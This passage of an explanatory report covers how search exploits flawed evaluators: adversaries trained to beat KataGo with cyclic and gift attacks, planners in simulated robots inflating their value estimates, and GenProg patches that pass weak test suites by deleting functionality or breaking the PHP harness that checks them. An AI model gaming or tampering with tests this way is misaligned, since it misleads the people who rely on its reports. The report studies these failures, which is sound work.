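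However, their experiments suggest that the problem arises under a wider range of conditions in these games. A high critical rate, which contributes to the problem, is common in real play. It exceeded 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled. It is unclear whether the same problem causes KataGo's errors in the endgame positions. A simpler explanation is KataGo's inability to tell winning moves from losing ones.

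### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

An opponent trained to beat KataGo benefits from finding positions where errors in KataGo's value network help the opponent, but little in KataGo's own search steers it toward those positions. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent, which they call an adversary. It could make only legal moves, but during training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position.

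The adversary used a modified version of Monte Carlo tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as playing strong moves. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network, so it could plan around mistakes that KataGo would actually make. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

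The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the rules that KataGo had trained on and was using, those areas then did not count, so KataGo lost. With just eight search visits per move, KataGo reduced the adversary's win rate to 15 per cent, but this rose to 88 per cent when the adversary simulated KataGo's search as well as its policy network. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

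They trained a second adversary against this corrected version, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. This adversary found the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The attack also worked on KataGo without the correction:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
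|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits. The fall in its opponent's win rate from 82 to 72 per cent between the two largest budgets could be due to chance, because each budget was tested in only 50 games and the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 69 to 91 per cent and 58 to 84 per cent. The overall fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

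Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but its attack is simple enough for people to copy. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### Why the value network notices too late

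For most of a typical game, the value network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then KataGo can no longer save it, and the loss usually decides the game.

KataGo's network evidently fails to recognise that a ring can be in danger. Its developer suggested that the network may use a local method to assess whether groups are safe, and that this method does not work for large groups. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a closed ring. The activity was similar in the earlier layers but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. When KataGo later trained on examples of the attack, the activity changed in the same places.

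Tree search offers little of its usual protection against this kind of error. The search detects the danger only when it examines a line that reaches the capture or the position just before it. Until then, the values in the tree stay high whether or not KataGo defends the ring, so the averages don't favor the defensive moves. A bigger tree is more likely to reach the capture while there is still time to prevent it. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

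### KataGo's search and its opponent's

More search helps KataGo against the attack. Its win rate rose from 2.7 per cent with 4,096 visits to 28 per cent with ten million, though it still lost most games. KataGo does choose the moves that build the ring, but if its search were causing the losses by exploiting errors in its own value network, more search should make it lose more often. In this report's terms, the search component inherits the objective of winning even against this opponent.

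The adversary finds the errors through its training, which optimises for whatever beats KataGo. Ordinary opponents rarely create the positions that trigger these errors, so the value network can be very accurate on average and still fail in nearly every game against the adversary. This resembles the rare exploit in the first section, except that the adversary has learned to produce the exploit instead of relying on chance.

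According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo builds on. The attack won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

The figures may still overstate how much protection search gives. The cyclic adversary never trained against KataGo using more than 131,072 visits, and it modelled KataGo as playing without search. An adversary trained against KataGo using ten million visits might win more often, though training it would take an enormous amount of compute.

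### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by changing its training data. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of self-play games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different form of the attack.

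Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each of the second defence's nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it could resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points.

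| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Example positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
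| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture, which saves a group of its stones that had seemed lost. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. When KataGo searches more, the gift attack loses more of its strength than the cyclic attacks do.

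The nine rounds of training gave KataGo narrow protection. It usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds when it used at least 16 visits, but each new adversary found another version of the cyclic attack, often by changing the size or shape of the small group inside the ring. Human players handle these variations easily, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning to recognize the danger in general.

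The two attacks on the final version of KataGo also show that the value of extra search depends on the attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train this version. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The adversary from the ninth round was trained with 26 per cent as much computing as KataGo, and it still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. A defence that works against an attack trained with little computing may therefore fail against one trained with more.

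Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, and faster ways of finding attacks would help.

Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer entirely through self-play to test whether convolutional networks were to blame, since many of the vulnerable Go programs used them. They estimate that it played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot fully explain the vulnerability,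 and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary play, though, and experiments by Tseng and colleagues show that a transformer can play very well and still be vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The newest official KataGo network in those experiments dates from May 2024, so the new networks need their own tests against freshly trained adversaries.

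The Chinese champion Ke Jie still regards the weakness as real. In August 2026, he said that people can beat the strongest Go programs with deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He did not present a test of KataGo's current networks.

A match in July 2026 shows how unusual such a win would be. The Korean champion Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, as technews reports in *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (2026). He won the deciding game by building territory and avoiding big fights. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, whereas the expert who used the cyclic attack won despite a nine-stone disadvantage.

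## Planning added to a simulated-robot controller

A Go program can calculate exactly how the board will look after each move. A robot controller usually has to learn from experience how the robot responds to its actions, so a search through possible movements relies on predictions that may be wrong.

Researchers often study this kind of search in simulators, where a program controls a virtual body such as a humanoid. At every time step the simulator gives the program a reward, such as for running forward without falling. The experiments below treat a high total reward as the intended objective. The reward the robot actually collects is also an independent measure, because the search maximises only a prediction of it.

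### How the planner chooses an action

The usual search method is model-predictive control. The controller uses a learned model to simulate many short sequences of actions, or plans, and scores each one. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the robot's new position. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that this frequent feedback corrects for the model's drift away from reality.

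For a plan of three actions, the score is:

V = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³Q(z₃, π(z₃))

R₀, R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for the three actions, and z₃ is the robot's predicted state after them. The policy network π proposes an action for any state without searching. The value function Q estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then following the policy network. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A longer plan has more reward terms before the final estimate.

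The final estimate usually makes up most of the score. For example, if the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, an accurate score is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The three predicted rewards contribute 2.97 of this, and the value function's final estimate contributes the other 97.03.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a planner that works like this at each time step:

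1. Take 24 three-action plans from the policy network and draw 488 more at random, centred on the plan from the previous time step.
2. Score all 512 plans and keep the best 64.
3. Average these 64, giving more weight to higher scores, and draw 488 new plans around the average.
4. After six rounds of scoring, pick one of the best 64, with higher-scoring plans more likely, and carry out its first action.

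### The same planner in two agents

Chang and colleagues compared two agents with similar networks, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 normally uses this planner. MR.Q also learns a model, but only because this gives it a useful internal description of the robot's state. Its policy network chooses actions directly, without planning. Chang and colleagues added the planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

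| Benchmark | Tasks | MR.Q | MR.Q with planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 5 | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 28 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 13 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 13 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Gym scores are scaled so that random actions score 0 and TD3, an older learning algorithm, scores 1. The other scores are total rewards divided by 1,000. Planning hurt most on Walker2d, a two-legged Gym robot, where MR.Q's total reward fell from 6,039 to 169. On the four-legged Ant, the reward rose slightly, from 6,901 to 7,068.

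With TD-MPC2, by contrast, planning improved results on 11 of the 12 DeepMind Control tasks in the comparison but worsened them on four of the five Gym tasks.

### Model accuracy

More accurate predictions did not always make planning more useful, although researchers have usually blamed failures of planning on the model because small errors in each predicted step can add up. On the 12 DeepMind Control tasks, MR.Q predicted the robot's next states with less error than TD-MPC2 on nine. Chang and colleagues also measured the gap between a plan's predicted value and the reward that followed in the simulator, and MR.Q had the smaller gap on eight tasks. On a task that requires a humanoid to stand, MR.Q's gap was 4.0 and TD-MPC2's was 41.2, yet planning lowered MR.Q's total reward by 757 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

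This second measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but a search tends to select plans whose value is overestimated. Two agents with the same average error can therefore get very different results from planning.

Other work also distinguishes a model's accuracy from its usefulness for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models on the TwoRoom task, and the least accurate was by far the best at reaching distant goals. The models also differed in how much past input they used, which might explain the result. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) instead changed the planner's score to better reflect whether the robot could reach the goal, and success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26 to 98 per cent. With this score, the most accurate model also became the best for planning over long distances.

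### How planning inflates the value estimates

Chang and colleagues trace MR.Q's decline to the way its value function learns. Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It adjusts the value function so that:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The right-hand side contains the value function's own estimate for the action that the policy network would take next. Without a planner, the policy network also chooses the robot's actions, so the recorded data include many actions like that one. Adding a planner changes this:

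1. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the data show the results of the planner's choices.
2. Training still asks for the value of the policy network's choice in s′, which the robot may never have tried in such a state.
3. With no data on that action, the estimate may be far too high. Training also pushes the policy network towards actions with high estimates, which makes overrated actions more likely to come up.
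4. The inflated estimate enters the target for the previous action, and from there spreads to earlier ones.
5. The planner uses the same value function to score its plans.

Suppose the policy network's next action is really worth 80, but the value function estimates its value at 120. If the current reward is 1, training pushes the estimate for the current action towards 1 + 0.99 × 120 = 119.8, although the correct target is 80.2.

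Training queries the evaluator on actions that differ from those in the data, which is an example of distribution shift. This process also makes the evaluator worse for future searches, whereas the optimizer's curse leaves it unchanged.

Ordinary trial and error would correct many of these mistakes. An agent that acts directly from its policy network soon tries an overrated action, gets less reward than predicted and lowers its estimate. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example to show how a planner can prevent this correction. The agent moves through six states, two of which end the attempt, and its value function overrates one of these endings. When the agent starts on the left, looking one step ahead finds the best route, so it never visits the overrated ending or learns that it is poor. When it starts on the right, the same error leads it to the wrong ending.

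KataGo mostly avoids this problem because its value network learns from the results of games that its own search played. Chang and colleagues could in principle do something similar by running the planner whenever training needs the value of a next action. But each training update uses 256 recorded steps, and each would need its own search.

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the rewards its policy network earned. The estimates were 15 per cent too high for a one-legged hopper, whose actions consist of four numbers, and 2,159 per cent too high for a running humanoid with hands, whose actions consist of 61.

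Chang and colleagues instead compared the estimates with the rewards the planner earned, and again found overestimation. Adding the planner to MR.Q caused overestimation on nearly every task they examined. The overestimation was lowest on Ant, the only one of these tasks where planning helped. TD-MPC2's overestimation was also high on the five tasks where planning hurt it.

This correlation alone does not establish the cause. Overestimation here is a percentage of the true reward, so a robot that falls over early will have a high percentage partly because it earned so little. Directly changing the value estimates is a better test.

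### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues built a new agent, MRS.Q, by adding the planner to MR.Q and increasing its value functions from two to ten. Both training and planning use the lowest of the ten estimates. The training target becomes:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × min[Q₁(s′, π(s′)), …, Q₁₀(s′, π(s′))]

Taking the minimum lowers the estimates most where they are least reliable, because value functions with different starting weights tend to give similar estimates for familiar actions and more varied ones for unfamiliar actions. If the estimates for a familiar action range from 98 to 102, taking the minimum lowers the action's value only slightly, to 98. If they range from 60 to 140 for an unfamiliar action, the minimum is 60, and the planner will probably choose another action.

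Overestimation fell sharply. MRS.Q scored 1.54 on Gym, 0.81 on the DeepMind Control Suite, 0.59 on HumanoidBench without hands, and 0.58 on HumanoidBench with hands. It outscored MR.Q with the planner added on all four benchmarks, but still scored slightly below MR.Q without a planner on the DeepMind Control Suite.

MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in some smaller ways. For example, it adds no random noise to its actions and it normalises its internal description of the robot's state. Chang and colleagues therefore changed one part of MRS.Q at a time:

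| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Five value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Twenty value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Lowest of two picked at random from the ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average of the ten when scoring plans | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

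The last row shows that the planner needs pessimism when comparing plans, even if pessimism was already used during training. The drop on Gym may be larger than the table suggests, since Chang and colleagues' scores for the individual tasks imply a fall of 0.72.

These results strongly support their explanation for Gym and for humanoids with hands, but less so for the DeepMind Control Suite. There, MRS.Q would still score about 0.77 with only two value functions, well above the 0.65 of MR.Q with the planner, so the smaller changes probably account for most of the recovery. Chang and colleagues suggest that pessimism matters less on these tasks because the robot gets frequent rewards and a fall does not end the attempt.

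It is also unclear how much the planning contributes. MRS.Q's lead over plain MR.Q on Gym is small, and the confidence intervals overlap. Chang and colleagues report the training time, but not the scores, of an MR.Q with ten value functions and no planner. That version took 16 hours to train on one Gym task, compared with 10 for ordinary MR.Q and 53 for MRS.Q. The lead is much larger on HumanoidBench, but there MRS.Q chose a new action at every time step and MR.Q only at every second one.

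The same fix, taking the lowest of ten estimates, raised TD-MPC2's average on all four benchmarks, most clearly on humanoids with hands, where it rose from 0.22 to 0.33.

Lin and colleagues instead reduce the mismatch by training the policy network to stay close to the planner's past actions, so that the value function has data on the actions it must evaluate. Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change too quickly during training to be a good target. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.44 on humanoids with hands, double TD-MPC2's score but below MRS.Q's 0.58. It did slightly worse than TD-MPC2 on the DeepMind Control Suite and on humanoids without hands.

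More recent methods apply pessimism selectively. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, start from Lin's method and lower a plan's final estimate more when the value functions disagree more about it. They also train the value function on several observed rewards at a time, so it relies less on its own estimates. Average reward rose from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task but fell from 852 to 658 on a running task, and results on both varied widely between training runs.

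*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores from several models and several plan lengths when choosing actions. It penalises uncertain estimates only when updating the policy network, and only on tasks where an attempt can end early. It matched the final performance of BMPC, an earlier relative of TD-MPC2, with 57 per cent fewer time steps.

### Failure with a perfect score

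Planning can also fail even when the model and the value function are both perfect. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states. In each state, one of the agent's ten possible actions moves it along the chain, and the other nine send it to a state it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

The planner draws 1,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score. Every plan that stays on the chain has a positive score, and every other plan correctly scores zero. Only one of the 10ⁿ possible plans of length n stays on the chain, so the chance of drawing it at least once is:

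1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Actions in each plan | Chance of finding a plan that stays on the chain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.996% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 million |

The search is entirely at fault here because it almost never generates a good long plan. Drawing more plans would help, but a ten-action search would need about 10 billion to have the same 63 per cent chance of generating a good plan that a three-action search has with 1,000. Searching fewer actions ahead takes much less computation, because the perfect value function can already identify the right first action.

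Practical planners improve their plans over several rounds, but that would not help much in the chain example because every failed plan scores zero, however close it came to succeeding. Suggestions from a good policy network would help. MR.Q's planner had such suggestions and planned only three steps ahead, so the example does not explain its poor results.

### Planner overfitting

Model error is another reason to restrict a search. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a planner can fit its plans to a model's errors, much as a statistical model can fit the noise in its data. It builds on a 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that planning with a lower discount factor, which gives less weight to distant rewards, can produce better results in the real environment. The best discount factor rises as the model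 learns from more data.

Arumugam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made the planner allow for random actions, and again when they limited the size of the policy network. The network experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft. They trained a model of the game on 40,000 recorded attempts, then used it to train policy networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual game, so searching a larger set of policies distorted the objective.

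They also prove a limit on how much reward a planner can lose by choosing the policy that looks best in its model:

loss ≤ (best policy − best allowed policy) + 2 × (largest model error for any allowed policy)

The first term compares the true values of two policies, and it shrinks as the planner considers more policies. The second term grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a policy whose value the model estimates very inaccurately. The best restriction on the set of policies balances these two effects.

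*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how strongly the safe planning distance depends on the model's accuracy. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. It then calculates a horizon within which such mistakes stay small. For rewards between 0 and 1, this horizon is:

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

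Here δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. The tolerance ε means that no policy can beat another by more than ε in the model and lose to it by more than ε in reality. The horizon is 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model 100 times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

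Shorter plans reduce the effect of model errors but make the score depend more on the value function. In the earlier example with a constant reward of 1, the value function supplies 97 per cent of the score of a three-action plan and 82 per cent of the score of a 20-action plan. An intermediate length is therefore often best. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the length of the plans on four control tasks and found the best results with between 6 and 14 actions. With 20 actions, performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the controller's usual setting.

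*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" and argues that it will systematically find the model's optimistic errors. The evidence for this is mixed when plans are short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because its plans were short and it replanned at every step.

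*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow the score's gradient to improve their plans exploit the model more than planners that sample at random. With ten-action plans, all the planners overestimated future reward by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. Some overestimation was to be expected, because the value function's training method was designed to favour high estimates.

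## Genetic search for software patches in GenProg

A robot planner scores its plans with a learned model, which may be wrong about how the robot moves. A software repair tool can instead run each candidate patch and observe what the program does. It still needs a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect, and most tools use the program's test suite, a set of inputs with a check on each result.

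GenProg, which appeared in 2009, repairs C programs. Its intended objective is to fix a bug without damaging anything else. The evaluator is the test suite and the harness, the code that runs the tests and reads their results. The score is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes.

### How GenProg evolves a patch

GenProg starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It then uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on biological evolution:

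1. Find the statements that run during the failing tests, since the bug is probably among them.
2. Create a population of variants of the program by mutation, which deletes one of these statements or copies in code from elsewhere in the program.
3. Run the tests on each variant to get its score, also known as its fitness.
4. Discard low-scoring variants. Combine the survivors' code with code from other versions of the program, a step called crossover, and mutate the results.
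5. Repeat until a variant passes every test or the time runs out.

An early version kept 40 variants. In each generation it discarded the worst 20, produced 20 children by crossing the survivors with the original program, and mutated all 40.

GenProg cannot write new statements. Its developers assumed that a program that handles something wrongly in one place often handles it correctly elsewhere, so the code for a fix may already exist in the program.

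A patch is plausible if the patched program passes every test in the suite, and correct if it fixes the bug. GenProg stops when it finds a plausible patch, so its usefulness depends on how many of the plausible patches it finds are also correct.

### Checking the reported repairs

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues ran the patched programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. They also checked two related tools: RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with a random one, and AE, which uses no randomness. The table includes their own tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

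| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches gave correct outputs even on the inputs in the test suite. GenProg had accepted these patches because some of the checks tested only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, where 0 means no error. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only this code, so a patched tool could write a completely wrong image and still pass if it finished normally. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave a wrong output on at least one test input.

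The harness for PHP, a programming language, used a test script that was itself written in PHP, and it ran that script with the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore pass by breaking the script that checked it. The harness also ignored the part of the exit code that records a crash, so a script that crashed counted as a success. Of 196 PHP patches, 167 were implausible. By these counts, libtiff and PHP account for all 304 implausible patches among the 414 that GenProg produced.

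Because of the PHP fault, the search component could produce patches that interfered with the tests used to evaluate them. GenProg found such patches through random edits alone, without any representation of the test harness.

The benchmark also had a fault that made GenProg's task harder. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than bugs. Leaving these out would raise GenProg's success rate from 1.9 per cent to at most 2.9 per cent.

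### Patches that delete code

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, either by deleting a statement or block of code or by inserting a return or exit statement that skipped it.

Deleting code works as an exploit when the test suite covers a feature only in a case where the feature fails. Suppose a program checks uploaded files and wrongly rejects a valid one. If the test suite includes this file but no file that the program should reject, a patch that deletes the whole check passes every test.

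GenProg's patches for libtiff removed a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to store, which reintroduced a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Other patches broke standard features, such as some kinds of decompression in gzip. Qi and colleagues point out that the same test suites may be good enough for human developers, who understand what a feature is for and are unlikely to remove it to make a test pass.

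Kali relies entirely on this exploit. It can make a condition always true or always false, make a function return early, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order and accepts the first patch that passes the tests. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try for each defect, while the older tools apparently had tens of thousands, and it usually found a patch within tens of minutes. Even with fewer candidates, it found plausible patches for more defects than GenProg did, and correct patches for one more.

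For two of Kali's three correct patches, the human developer had also just deleted an "if" statement, so the patches are not evidence that deletion is a good way to fix bugs. Qi and colleagues don't recommend Kali for repair, but its patches often pointed to the exact code that the developer later changed. Kali is also a useful baseline, because GenProg's mutation and crossover gave no better results on these defects than removing code in a fixed order.

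The same pattern appeared in Java. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, Nopol, on 224 bugs. The tools found plausible patches for 47 of the bugs. The researchers judged 11 of the 84 different patches correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 12.

### The rerun with stronger tests

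If weak tests caused GenProg's failures, better tests should lead it to correct patches. To check this, Qi and colleagues repaired the harness, made the libtiff scripts check the output, and added tests that exposed the fault in each of GenProg's plausible but incorrect patches. They then repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, using the same random seed.

GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all plausible but wrong. Qi and colleagues then added one more test for each of the two defects and reran GenProg, which produced no patches.

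The weak tests explain why GenProg had so many false successes, but not why it had so few real ones. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the second.

One explanation is that GenProg's search space, the set of all patches it could make, contained no correct patches for these defects. A later tool, SPR, can make a wider range of changes, and its search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. If the correct patch is missing, more searching won't find it, and stronger tests can only reject the wrong patches, leaving no patch at all.

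The other explanation is that the score gave the search no guidance. Most of the defects had only one failing test. If a suite has 100 tests, the unpatched program scores 99 and a plausible patch scores 100, so an edit that makes half of the necessary change doesn't raise the score. The planner in the previous section's chain of states had the same problem, because every failed plan scored zero. When partial progress doesn't raise the score, genetic search is little better than random search, and RSRepair's developers reported that purely random search found patches faster than GenProg.

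If the search failed for lack of guidance, a correct patch might exist, and a finer score, such as one that gives credit for partly correct output, might lead to it. The tests would then be partly at fault, since a test suite can accurately identify correct patches and still be too coarse to guide a search. The comparison with SPR makes it more likely that, for most of these defects, GenProg's search space contained no correct patch, though it could contain correct patches that SPR's does not.

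Weak tests become a problem again when the search space is larger. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined 1,104 search spaces. A space typically contained at most one correct patch for a defect, but orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed all the tests. Enlarging the space could cause a tool to find fewer correct patches, because it had more candidates to test and more wrong ones it might accept first.

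If a search space contains one correct patch and k wrong but plausible ones, and the tool tries them in random order, the first plausible patch it finds is correct with probability 1 / (k + 1). With 100 wrong patches, this probability is about 1 per cent. Tests that eliminate 99 of the wrong patches raise it to 50 per cent. But if the space contains no correct patch, the probability is zero however good the tests are.

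Better tests and a better search space are therefore both necessary, and improving one alone may achieve little. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, gives the example of Opad, a tool that adds checks for crashes and memory errors. Opad rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches, but when its developers built it into SPR, SPR correctly repaired only one more bug. Extra tests also take time to run, which leaves less time for trying candidates.

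Another option is to use information from outside the tests. The tool Prophet searches much the same kinds of changes as SPR, but it learns from past human patches which changes tend to be correct and tries similar ones first. According to Qi and colleagues, Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with 12 for SPR and 2 for GenProg.

### Independent tests on student programs

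Qi and colleagues judged patches partly by hand. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a more uniform independent measure. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from students in an introductory course. Each program had two test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment's requirements and one generated automatically from a model solution. The repair tool used one suite, and the researchers used the other to measure the quality of its patches.

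When GenProg used the instructor's tests to score patches, it found a plausible patch for 59.9 per cent of the programs that failed at least one of those tests. Its median patch passed only 75 per cent of the generated tests. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its original name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. Passing the tests used in the search while failing others is another form of overfitting.

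Patches were much worse when the roles were reversed, with generated tests guiding the search and the instructor's tests judging the result. One assignment was to find the median, or middle value, of three numbers. A student's program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number in almost every case where the second was smaller than the first:

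| Input | Correct answer | Student's program | After GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | None | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The first row is the only generated test in which the second number is smaller than the first, so the new rule passed the whole generated suite. The other three rows come from the instructor's suite, where the patch fixed one result and broke two. With a different random seed, GenProg found a much more sensible patch, which returned the third number only after ruling out the other two. Both patches had a perfect score, so GenProg's scoring did not favor the better one.

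Larger test suites led to better patches. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the instructor's tests, the patches passed fewer of the generated tests. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, and combining several patches by majority vote helped very little.

The tools' effect also depended on how many tests the original program passed. When it passed most of them, the tools were at least as likely to break something as to fix it. Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools fixed more than they broke in programs that failed many tests. This conclusion is doubtful for GenProg, because their plotted trend shows a net loss for programs that had passed fewer than 75 per cent of the tests.

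The students overfitted as well. They could submit their homework repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, and their final versions often failed some of the generated tests. Smith and colleagues write that repair tools already outperform beginners "in some cases and settings", but they do not say which. Their direct comparison found that the tools' patches were more consistent than the students', but it found no significant difference in quality.

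### When a different patch is acceptable

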